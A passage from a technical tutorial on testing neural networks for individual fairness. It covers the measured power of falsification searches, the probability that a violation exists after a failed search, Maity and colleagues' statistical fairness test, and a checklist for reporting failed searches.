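| Share of u that violates the property | Random draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
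| 1% | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A tester who planted only violations of the first kind would conclude that both searches almost never fail.

The number of planted violations limits how precisely the tester can estimate the search's power. If a search finds 19 out of 20, the estimate is 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.999. If it finds all of them, the rule for zero hits applies to the misses, so the search has to find 59 out of 59 to support a claim of at least 0.95 power with 95% confidence.

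### From power to the chance of a violation

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the network violates the property. If the search has power w and the tester confirms every find, the probability of a violation after a failed search is

π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + 1 − π).

If a violation is as likely as not before the search (π = 0.5), a failed search with a power of 0.6 leaves a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, that one exists. With a power of 0.95, the probability is about 5%.

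A π of 0.5 is too low for networks that nobody has tried to make fair. Fairify found violations in 22 of 25 networks, which puts π at 0.88 or more for networks like these. With π at 0.88, the chance of a violation after a failed search is 75% if the search has a power of 0.6, and 27% if it has a power of 0.95. The chance is lower after the same failed search if the network was probably fair to begin with.

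A second search helps less if it tends to miss the same violations as the first. Suppose that half of all violating networks have violations that are easy to find, which a search detects with a power of 0.99, and the other half have hidden ones, which it detects with a power of 0.2. The average power is about 0.6. If two such searches failed independently, both would miss with a probability of about 0.16. In fact, both miss 64% of the hidden cases and almost none of the easy ones, so the probability is 0.32. A second gradient search with new random seeds has this weakness. A genetic search or a solver is more likely to find what the first search missed, and the tester can check this by running both searches on the same planted violations.

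These percentages depend on which violations were planted. SuperSimple's competition results show that the power can be high for one kind of violation and zero for another. Unless the tester can argue that the planted violations resemble those the network might really have, the measured power shows that the search works but doesn't give a credible probability of fairness.

### A statistical test of individual fairness

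Maity, Xue and colleagues, in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, combine a gradient search with a significance test. An auditor collects n people with known correct outcomes. For each person x, the search moves for a fixed time towards a similar person x′ for whom the model's loss is higher, with a penalty on the distance between the two. The auditor then computes the ratio

r = loss at x′ / loss at x.

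The ratio is at least 1 because the search only increases the loss. A ratio near 1 means that the search found no similar person whom the model serves much worse. If S is the average of the n ratios and V their standard deviation, the test rejects fairness at the 5% level when

S − 1.645 · V/√n > δ.

The auditor chooses the tolerance δ. Maity and colleagues suggest 1.25, by analogy with a guideline in US employment law that any group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. For classifiers, they offer a version that compares error rates instead of losses. With δ = 1.25, an error rate of 10% may then rise to at most 12.5%.

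Suppose S = 1.4 and V = 2. With 1,000 people, the left side is about 1.30 and the test rejects fairness. With 400 people, it is about 1.24 and the test doesn't reject, although the average ratio is the same.

When the true average ratio is within the tolerance, the test wrongly rejects the model at most about 5% of the time, given a large sample that the model was not trained on. It doesn't limit missed unfairness to the same extent. A gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the similar person for whom the model performs worst, so Maity and colleagues define the ratio by what their search reaches in a fixed time. This makes the result reproducible, but, as they acknowledge, the test can detect only unfairness that the search finds. If the model's gradients are masked, x′ stays close to x, the ratios stay close to 1 and the test passes the model.

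Even with a perfect search, passing this test would not show that the universal property holds, because the test concerns an average. In the triangle network, 0.1% of values of u lead to discrimination. If the loss quadrupled for that share of people and stayed the same for everyone else, the average ratio would be 1.003, far below 1.25. An auditor who wants to know whether the model is unfair on average may accept this result, but it is not evidence that no violating pairs exist.

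### What to report after a failed search

A reader can judge a failed search only if the tester states the following:

1. **The property.** Give the input condition, the output condition, the tolerance and the decision rule, including how the model treats ties. State the permitted range of every feature and which protected values the search compared.
2. **The network.** Identify the exact version and its numerical precision, and say whether the search ran on the deployed network or a substitute.
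3. **The search.** Name the tool and its version, and give the step size, number of restarts, time limit, source of the starting points and number of network runs. Include every run, not only the last.
4. **The random sample.** Give the distribution, the number of independent draws and the resulting upper limit with its confidence level. Keep these draws separate from the inputs that the guided search generated.
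5. **The power.** State how many violations the tester planted, how common they were in the modified networks, and how many the search and a random baseline found.
6. **Signs of trouble.** Report the largest violation margin, the share of steps with a zero gradient, and the number of crashes, timeouts and invalid candidates.
7. **The verifier's results.** List the parts of the domain that a sound verifier proved and the best upper bound, and mark everything else "unknown".

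For the triangle network, a tester might report finding no violation in 1,000 uniform draws of u, or in 1,000 gradient searches started from further uniform draws. The log would show a largest margin of −1 and a zero gradient at every starting point, so the gradient searches never moved and only added 1,000 random draws. If the program tested both values of p at each of these extra draws, the tester can lower the upper limit from 0.3% to 0.15%, but should not claim that a gradient search of the network failed to find a violation.
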